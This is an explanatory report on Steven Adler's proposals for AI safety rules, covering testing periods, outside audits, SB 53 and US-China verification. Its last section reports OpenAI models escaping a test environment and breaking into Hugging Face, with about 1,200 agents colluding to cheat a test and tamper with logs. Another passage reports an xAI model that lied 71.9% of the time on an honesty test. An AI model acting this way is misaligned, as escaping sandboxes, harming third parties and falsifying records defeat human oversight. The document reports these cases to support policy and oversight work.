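# Steven Adler's policy proposals for AI companies and governments

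## Who Steven Adler is and why he wants rules that bind every company

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher and writer who lives in San Francisco. From 2020 to 2024 he worked at OpenAI, where he led product safety and later the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Since spring 2025 he has written *Clear-Eyed AI*, a newsletter in which he proposes rules for AI companies and governments. His proposals share the premise that competition keeps even well-meaning companies from taking as much care as they would like, and that some safety practices therefore have to bind every company.

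A few terms come up throughout his work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its safety tests and their results. Safety frameworks and system cards both began as voluntary commitments that no law required companies to keep.

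### Four years at OpenAI

Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 staff. Within a week or so, his manager, Mira Murati, told him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast interview from May 2025, he divided his time at OpenAI into four jobs. The first was product safety. OpenAI had no content policy yet, and its filter for harmful text was very inaccurate, so he began by adjusting the confidence levels at which it flagged text. He then led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before it finished training until the first approvals for early use. After that he moved to the governance team and tested for dangerous capabilities with a colleague, Rosie Campbell. In his last job, he worked on AI agents and on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI),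 roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The GPT-4 launch seems to have shaped his later thinking. By his account, it split the staff. Some asked whether GPT-4 itself could do harm, while others worried that releasing it would start a race, a worry that no amount of extra testing could settle. He said that once the model was on the market, many people had commercial reasons to start a race.

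Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and announced it on X on 27 January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said that no lab knew how to solve alignment, the problem of keeping AI working toward human goals. He said the companies were stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", where a lab that wants to be responsible still has to hurry because others can cut corners to catch up. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring forward some releases in response to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

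That spring, Adler and eleven other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company's nonprofit should keep control of its business. He also started his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. By the end of April 2025, he had used it to publish a call for companies to monitor their own use of AI, a proposal for a minimum period of safety testing, and an essay with much of his reasoning for both.

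### Why he does not rely on a race to the top

The essay responds to the idea of a "race to the top," which Anthropic has popularized. In such a race, one company's good safety practice pushes its rivals to copy it so they can keep up. By leading the industry while being careful, a company shows that it can do both. Customers may then expect the same care from other companies, regulators can point to a working example, and researchers who care about safety will want to work at the careful company.

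This has happened to some extent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, as Anthropic did, though the documents vary widely in detail. In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), Adler grants that competition can improve safety, at least where customers notice the fault. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and companies hurry to fix it; he cites a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), arguing that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. The logic is easy to see, since a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell.

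Adler objects that neither pressure to be safer nor one company's good example guarantees that every relevant developer will adopt safe enough practices. He calls this the "adoption problem." Anthropic often cites its safety framework as proof that the race to the top works, but Meta published its own framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is long enough for a company to release more than one generation of models. As far as Adler knows, Anthropic has never claimed that the race would be enough without regulation.

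Adler bases part of his explanation for the slow spread on what he saw at OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed some use of its models without a guardrail, OpenAI took that into account in deciding whether to allow the same use. If people could already get the service elsewhere, offering it seemed to add little risk. Each company can apply this reasoning to the others, lowering the standard a little each time.

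A company that keeps to its standard can spend weeks on careful testing, during which a rival that tests less may catch up or pull ahead. In a podcast interview with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, Frazier and Adler's *Scaling Laws* (2025), Adler said companies believe that if they lose their place at the frontier, they also lose their say in how the technology develops, so they look for safeguards that let them keep their lead. He calls this "regretful racing" and also applies the term to the United States and China.

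Adler also thinks the "race to the top" metaphor fails for companies that are far behind. For such a race to end well, a company that was losing badly would have to drop out, but he expects a company that thinks winning is extremely important to take bigger risks as it falls behind. He sees no real protection against this at present.

Careless AI companies can harm people other than their own customers. Adler compares AI with cars, which American manufacturers test by driving them into a wall at 35 miles per hour. He imagines a manufacturer that runs the test at 10 miles per hour and reports that the car came out fine, and he thinks some AI companies test their models in much the same way. He says the buyer of a badly tested car bears most of the risk, while an AI model can harm many people who never use it. This slightly understates the danger cars pose to others, since they kill many pedestrians,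 but the correction helps his case because governments set safety standards for every car manufacturer. A single AI developer can be enough to expose the public to the worst dangers. If four companies stop their models from helping with a biological weapon and a fifth, equally capable, does not, the precautions of the first four protect the public very little.

The argument depends on the fifth company being equally capable. Rinehart's point about incentives could hold for the industry as a whole while Adler's holds for its least careful member. But if that member's models always lagged far behind, its carelessness might do limited damage. Adler doubts such companies will stay behind. He told Frazier he suspects that many developers, as they catch up to the frontier, will not put resources into the tests for biological and chemical risks that OpenAI and Anthropic run.

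But competition cannot explain everything he complains about. He notes, for example, that OpenAI had not run free, public tests for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. Running them took him an hour and cost about 20 cents. An hour's delay would not let a rival pull ahead, so some of the problem must be neglect. A legal minimum would address neglect too, but the example is a reason to be wary when companies blame competition for their shortcomings.

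Adler wants to pair the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum practices for every frontier developer. He says voluntary commitments don't provide that floor because companies often fail to keep them and may not publicize their failures. He was surprised by how quickly the world settled for such promises. In 2023 Altman told Congress that he favored what amounted to a licensing system for training frontier models, but by 2025 he no longer thought this was the right approach. Without a law, Adler likes conditional commitments, in which a company promises to do something if named rivals do it too. He also wants companies to say plainly whether they think a policy is harmful no matter who adopts it, or harmful only to a company that adopts it alone.

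In May 2025 Adler wished AI companies would admit they were racing against their own better judgment, but he did not expect them to. Some have since done so. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that OpenAI could not handle the danger alone and that enforcing formal safety standards would require international coordination, according to a summary in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI progress. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes his plan as cooperation between labs and between countries, with more outside observers. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

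In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to the labs' calls for limits by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

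### How much AI law the states are really making

Opponents of a legal floor often say that the United States already has too much AI regulation on the way. In mid-2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget package, and supporters of the moratorium repeatedly said that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Adler asked online whether anyone had broken the number down. Readers were interested, so he did it himself by reading the bills and reviewing other people's analyses. He published the result on 1 July as *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025).

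Adler found that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI. Of those that were, roughly 90% put no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. About 80% of proposed state bills never become law. Out of 1,000 bills, then, about 600 would concern AI, about 60 of those would put specific requirements on developers, and about 12 would become law if they passed at the usual rate. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier development. At the same rate, 40 proposals would produce about eight new laws.

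Adler has support from Dean Ball. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites both Adler's analysis and the view of Ball, then an official in the Trump White House's science office, that only a few dozen of the bills amounted to substantive regulation. The Trump administration has pressed for federal rules that would override the states' own, so Ball had no obvious motive to understate the number.

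The count still has limits. It rests largely on one person's reading, and Adler hedged it accordingly. It covers duties on AI developers, so a law that burdens a hospital or an employer for using AI would barely affect it. The number of laws is also a poor measure of their effect, because a single strict statute in a large state could affect every frontier company that does business there.

Congress passed the package that same week without the moratorium. The law firm Goodwin reported the defeat in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) and still described the bills as "a legislative tsunami". In *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), the Free State Foundation counted over 800 bills in 2026 by March and argued that lawmakers have had little chance to study the costs and benefits. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has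 cited a figure of 1,200 and complained that fifty states are going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes that picture.

Adler says critics who complain about conflicting laws should name the conflicts instead of implying them with a large number. The American Civil Liberties Union and a Brown University center later published a study of 1,804 state and federal bills, which found that lawmakers often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). Shared wording makes direct contradictions between laws less likely, although a company that operates in many states may still have trouble with small differences in definitions.

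### Whether the warnings are advertising

Other critics distrust the warnings themselves. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction can also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. The writer Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling", and in *Dear AI Companies* he says it is hypocritical and harms the mental health of the millions of people who hear it.

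Adler replied in a 2026 essay, *AI safety warnings are not marketing hype*, which the Roots of Progress Institute lists among his work. He had already argued the point in his two 2025 interviews. On The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed the excitement among OpenAI staff about their models' growing skill at programming. Many outsiders dismissed this excitement as hype, but Adler knew a number of the people involved and did not think they were faking it. Even supposing there was some hype, he asked what people would want to happen if the claim was also partly true. The show's host, Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 before its release, added that in those months Altman would talk speculatively about future abilities that Labenz had already seen in the model.

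A second argument, which he made to Frazier, concerns admissions that hurt the company making them. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their newest models, without safeguards, could help a student with some scientific training do much more harm with biological or chemical weapons. Adler thinks OpenAI in particular would gladly have concluded that its models had not reached that point, since admitting it was against the company's interest. This argument is stronger for specific test results than for general talk of extinction, which commits a company to nothing, though even a frightening test result might impress some buyers.

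Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers evidence that does not depend on the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also points out that the heads of the companies were giving these warnings before they had companies. The survey shows that the worry is sincere and widespread, but not that it is correct. Alexander considers another version of the charge, that companies exaggerate the danger so that the government will shut out smaller competitors. OpenAI's resistance to mandatory audits seems inconsistent with such a plan.

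In *The AI safety vibe shift*, the journalist Casey Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing and of seeking favorable rules, but still thinks the warnings deserve attention. Adler's proposals require less trust than that, since he wants people to be able to rely on an AI system's safety even if they actively mistrust its developer. A reader who believes the warnings are advertising has as much reason as Adler to want someone outside the company to check. He proposes required safety testing, agreements between countries, disclosure with outside checks, protection for whistleblowers, honest chatbots, and monitoring of how AI is used.

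## Required safety testing, at home and between countries

Required testing is the most concrete part of the minimum standards that Adler wants for every frontier developer. He made two proposals in spring 2025, when no American law specified how thoroughly a company had to test its models. One concerns which versions of a model a company tests, and the other concerns how long it spends testing.

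### Testing what a model could become

An ordinary safety test can make a model look less dangerous than it could become. The model may refuse a task it is able to do, need some extra training to do it well, or make formatting errors. Adler recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-3.5, and sometimes GPT-4, failed tests by misplacing brackets in a common data format. Simple scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools or checks its work, can fix such errors.

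To see past these failures, a company can build a task-specific version of its model by giving a copy extra training, called fine-tuning, on one dangerous task. For virology, it would assemble specialized data, fine-tune the copy on that data and then test it. The result is closer to a worst case, such as what a thief with the right data might get out of the model. Adler argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that every leading company should do this.

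Only OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models for safety tests. Adler called the commitment "truly laudable", but after reviewing the public reports he could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. According to a Financial Times report from April 2025, reposted by Goldbach (2025), OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model and had never reported how newer ones such as o1 would score. Adler told the Financial Times that if OpenAI was not following through, the public deserved to know. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also said, correctly, that no standard required fine-tuning, and Adler objects to the lack of such a requirement.

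Within days OpenAI revised its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report Adler's objection that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see the document updated. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it changed how it tests because it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them. How well this works depends largely on how often the deeper dives happen.

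Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague of Adler's who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario, commented that he was surprised and sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm. When their team began testing for dangerous capabilities in 2022, he had warned that the work would be "worse than useless" without it. He recalled that everyone agreed but settled for weaker methods in the meantime.

Another reader pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolding for it. Adler agreed, and added that companies sometimes already have internal versions specialized for a domain and do not seem to test even those. He sees many middle-ground improvements for companies that cannot or will not do the full tests, and testing these specialized versions looks like one of the less demanding ones. Because scaffolding keeps improving, companies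 also can't treat a pass at release as permanent.

OpenAI came closer to Adler's proposal in August 2025, with a study of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain once it was released. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies to stop refusing requests and to do better at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) lists 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while METR counted eight. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

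The review led to better tests. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a biology test that had overstated their performance, and added training data that resembled it more closely. ProtocolQA mattered because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. METR asked what results would put a model in the "High" risk category, where OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release. A law requiring task-specific tests would leave the same gap unless it also required companies to publish their thresholds, or at least show them to a regulator.

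### A minimum testing period

On 16 April 2025 Adler published *A "minimum testing period" for frontier AI*. He proposed that every frontier model be tested for at least a fixed period before release, so that a company would not fall behind for testing carefully.

In this example with invented numbers, two rival companies each choose a full test or a short one. Each pair of numbers shows how well the two companies do, with Company A's number first.

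| | B runs a full test | B runs a short test |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs a full test** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A runs a short test** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

A does better with a short test whether B runs a full one (8 to 6) or a short one (4 to 2). B faces the same choice, so both run short tests and get 4 each, when full tests would have given them 6 each. A promise to test fully would not hold, since whoever broke it would gain 2. A minimum testing period rules out short tests, so both companies get 6. A penalty of more than 2 for short tests would also work, because a full test would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. These numbers exclude harm to the public, which would strengthen the case for a rule.

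In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Adler (2025) suggests that the testing period cover the leading frontier systems, which the law would identify by objective inputs such as the computing power or data used to build them. Otherwise developers could decide for themselves which models count. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, as Goldman and Kahn note.

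The article doesn't set a number of days for testing. Adler called the testing period "far from a panacea", and he told The Cognitive Revolution that minimums could also cover staff, computing power, the threats a company tests for and its methods. For people who dislike a fixed period, he pointed to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required companies training the largest models to put a safety plan on record, and could have made them liable if they behaved unreasonably and their model caused a catastrophe. This liability resembles the penalty in the illustration, but it would apply only after a catastrophe.

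Outside testers often get very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed, which miclchen collected using an AI model and spot-checked. Some of these periods are below.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
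| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests, and all of these were shorter. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The companies' own testing may have lasted longer, and many models are missing from the list because nobody disclosed a figure. Still, the trend since GPT-5 is not encouraging. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributes the pressure on testers to the pace of development and fast-rising computing costs, while the models are also becoming harder to measure.

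A fixed period could backfire, according to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that models the race as a game between two companies. Each company's product improves with development time, but whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market, so both release earlier than would be best for society. Qi then adds a mandatory wait between announcing that a system is finished and releasing it. Suppose both companies would otherwise have released after ten months, and the law imposes a three-month wait. They announce after seven months and still release after ten, but the system has had only seven months of work. In Qi's model, any such wait, however short, leaves society worse off than no rule.

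The result depends on two assumptions that fit Adler's proposal poorly. Qi assumes that development stops when the wait begins, so nothing the company learns while waiting can improve the model or its safeguards. But Adler's testing period is meant to find problems while the company can still act on them. Qi also assumes that a better model does less harm. That is plausible for harm from ordinary unreliability, but a more capable model usually poses a greater risk of helping someone make biological weapons.

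Qi does identify a real difficulty, which is deciding when the testing period starts. If a company can start it with a half-finished model, it has good reason to. A law would have to say which changes restart the period, without discouraging companies from fixing faults they discover. Qi finds that a minimum quality standard avoids this problem and can produce the best outcome for society, which favors Adler's broader floor over a fixed time alone. But Qi concedes that a vaguely defined standard may turn into a delay in practice, and OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds suggest that a precise one would be hard to agree on.

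METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release can come too late, because a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody intended.

Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that his testing rule might delay a model's public release while the company went on using it for sensitive work. He would therefore require meaningful testing before the company uses the model internally for anything other than the tests themselves. METR likewise asks for testing before widespread internal use, and it still considers testing before release likely to be necessary.

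Theft is harder to address with Adler's proposal, because testing a model for longer doesn't secure it. The testing itself can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. Axios reports that they did so autonomously. A required testing period would therefore need minimum security rules, or the extra weeks could add to the danger.

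### What Washington asks for

Adler wanted Congress or the states to require testing by law. President Biden had ordered companies to test their models and share the results with the government before release, but President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. By 2026, however, his administration was considering a formal review of new models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes.

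An executive order followed in June. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, a figure already cut from 90, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. The 30 days is a maximum, whereas Adler was asking for a minimum testing period. The order also describes the framework as voluntary, so companies can decline to take part.

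The government has been stricter than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare described the outcome as a de facto licensing system. Such a system could stop a dangerous release, but it gives companies little idea of what they must do to pass. Under Adler's proposal, companies would know the requirements in advance, and a careful company could plan to meet them.

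OpenAI has also changed its public position. It opposed SB 1047 partly by arguing that such rules should be federal, and Adler said in 2025 that he did not believe it would support a federal version either. In 2026 the company proposed national requirements that would override state laws and strengthen the government's own testing center. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI described the override in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Adler's doubt looks partly right, because a company could support this plan for years before it had to pass a demanding test. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. This is closer to what Adler had in mind, as he had made the comparison with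 aviation a year earlier.

### Why being first would not be enough

The two companies in the illustration are under the same government. A testing law that binds them but not a third company in China might give that company the lead. This is a common and politically effective argument against AI regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used the idea of a race with China to seek looser rules and military partnerships, and questions whether that idea reflects China's actual priorities.

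In *"Contain and verify" is the real endgame of US-China AI competition* (22 May 2025), Adler takes the competition seriously but thinks people misunderstand what winning would involve. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* similarly criticizes the race metaphor, arguing that the space race had a clear goal, landing people on the Moon, while the AI race has no defined finish line.

Even if the United States safely builds a powerful AI system first, China can still build one a year later. A Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time would be a grave threat, and an American system that could do the same to China more reliably would not remove that threat. The United States therefore needs China never to build certain kinds of AI. China has the same reason to want the United States not to build them, so Adler describes the interest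 in containment as mutual.

Each country would also need to verify that the other had stopped. A rival that continued in secret might overtake the leader, or lose control of its own system while rushing to catch up. Adler calls the methods for checking this verifiable non-development, and in 2025 he considered them badly understudied. He wants governments to invest in them and write treaties that use them. Even someone who cared only about winning would find them useful, because the winner could not otherwise confirm that the loser had given up. They could also let the two countries slow down before either had won, or avoid the race.

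Proving that something is not happening is difficult, and AI development is easier to hide than a missile silo. Adler thinks models become reliably more capable with more data and more computer chips, so inspectors could look for large numbers of chips, which need data centers and a great deal of power. But the number of chips needed for a given ability may fall over time, and DeepSeek, a much smaller company than OpenAI, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model within months. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites could miss a project like that.

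Adler's last step is to lower the stakes. He would "harden" the world so that powerful AI could do less damage, and have the countries cooperate on safety standards. Hardening would make imperfect verification more acceptable, because a country that can withstand some cheating does not need to detect all of it. The United States has not done well on hardening in at least one area. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) lists a "hollowed-out" public health sector among the reasons the country might be unprepared for a human-made pathogen.

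Adler's most concrete example of the problem also comes from biology. A week after "Contain and verify", he wrote his Lawfare article in response to Claude Opus 4, the model that prompted Anthropic's warning about biological weapons. Anthropic had tightened its security and trained the model to refuse questions about such weapons. Adler expected other developers to build equally capable models within months because he thought the field had few secret techniques left.

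Adler's worst case is an equally capable model that anyone can download. The developer could not keep safeguards on it, and American testing laws would not apply if the developer were abroad. When Anthropic tested a DeepSeek model in early 2025, it found few if any guardrails against questions about biological weapons, though Adler notes that Anthropic had some incentive to report this. The model was not yet very capable in that field.

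He also considers that the danger may be smaller than it looks, because few people want to commit mass murder and the materials may be harder to get than the knowledge. He answers that Anthropic had included acquiring materials in its tests, and that he would not take comfort in assuming its assessment was wrong. Axios reports that experts still disagree sharply about the size of the risk. But Adler's argument about treaties requires only that both governments fear terrorists with such weapons. The two countries could cooperate on this even if they agreed on little else, and he notes that countries have negotiated bans on chemical weapons before.

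Readers of "Contain and verify" doubted that this could work. One argued that containment would eventually have to bind everyone on Earth, and that hardening would be as useless against a superintelligent AI as the best human chess players are against the best programs. Adler did not dispute that everyone would have to take part. He replied that he wanted people who favored racing to see how hard winning would be, and that the conditions for winning would also help countries call off the race. This does not answer the chess comparison. If that comparison is correct, the proposal would have to rely almost entirely on containment.

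Another reader could think of no reason for China to yield. Adler partly concedes this in his essay, where he says China might yield only to a truly dominant American lead, which is far from assured. A reply in the same discussion proposed that the two countries agree to build powerful AI only together, so that neither has to give it up. Another suggestion was that spying might help, because if each side already knows much of what the other is doing, they may be willing to accept imperfect inspections.

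By 2026 the idea had gained supporters, but the tools still lagged behind. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post that backs tracking and verifying computing power, argues that proven technology at home would strengthen the American position in treaty talks. The post leaves the technical plan to someone who knows the subject better. One critic replied that the scheme would concentrate power dangerously. Adler's treaties could have the same problem, since somebody has to control the inspections.

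Employees of the leading labs also signed an open letter that year calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) wants that option prepared now. Until the Hugging Face break-in, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because the tools for doing it "are not good".

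## Disclosure, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers

A testing requirement does little good if nobody outside the company can find out whether the company complied. Adler addressed this problem in a February 2026 post, *Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework*, published shortly after a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Adler looked into the accusation himself.

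### How OpenAI read its own rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. It was the first model the company classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on such models in case they act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

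OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. But it also said that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

Adler found this unconvincing and thought the original wording was clear. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, and in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* he adds an objection that holds even if OpenAI read the wording correctly. OpenAI was not certain that the model had dangerous hacking abilities, but classed it as High because it could not rule them out. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the same way, he argues, it would have had to apply the safeguards under either reading. OpenAI could answer that its substitute tests and experts did rule out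 long-range autonomy, but that conclusion depends on tests the company chose and judgments its own staff made.

No outside body had the authority to settle the question before the release. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Adler concluded companies should not be allowed to check their own work. In other work, he has pressed OpenAI to say whether it runs the tests it promised, and on which models, and to publish figures on its users' mental health. The results should convince even people who mistrust the developer, so someone other than the developer has to check them.

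The case for an outside checker holds even if everyone involved is honest. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had those capabilities could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

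xAI gave way more plainly. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model made for coding.

Gallagher thinks Adler's complaint does not go far enough, because the companies also write the standards they grade themselves against. Shortly before California's new law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, while its more detailed framework stayed voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find it compliant. This is a good reason to pair outside checks with the minimum standards Adler wants.

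### What the law makes companies disclose

The California law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they are following it. In the framework, a company must explain how it will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

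SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check that it followed its framework. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an earlier version of the bill would have required third-party audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. He said this made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing".

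The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz writes that he would not delay a release by even a day if the fines were his only concern. He also points out that the law penalizes OpenAI for making a good commitment and being open about not meeting it, while a company that had promised less would have had no such commitment to break. California's attorney general would not say whether an investigation was under way.

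Dean Ball, whose view of the state bills supported Adler's, has said that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices, and that the law's flexibility on standards is arguably a strength. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical standards but denies that this means companies should. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies follow the rules.

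The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, about the rate Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A fine that size could affect when a company releases a model. The power to evaluate models also comes closer to what Adler asks for, since the Commission does not have to take the company's word for the result.

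### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI did not find out for about a week because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, Fortune (2026) reports. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July, and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported it to the police. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

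Gaps in both laws left the incident uncovered. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told KQED that it was the first major example of a highly capable model escaping "in a way that actually harmed a third party". But SB 53 as passed defines a critical safety incident largely by death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that injures nobody may not qualify.

The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market. According to *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by the think tank cep, there was no clear channel for reporting that incident to the EU's AI Office because the test was internal and one of the models involved was unreleased. cep notes that developers run their most demanding tests before release, when the exemption applies. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigators also cover test flights.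 Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, over agents that had got out of test environments. Some lawyers expect the research exemption to hinder these investigations.

Experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the models may have reached a risk category that required OpenAI, under its own framework, to pause their development. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they had.

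According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised a public technical report and a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in total. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt (2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope.

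noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact their report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The review was useful even on these terms. It found that about 1,200 agents were involved, and that agents worked together for days to cheat on their test, including by trying to tamper with logs. A company writing the only account of the incident might well have played this down.

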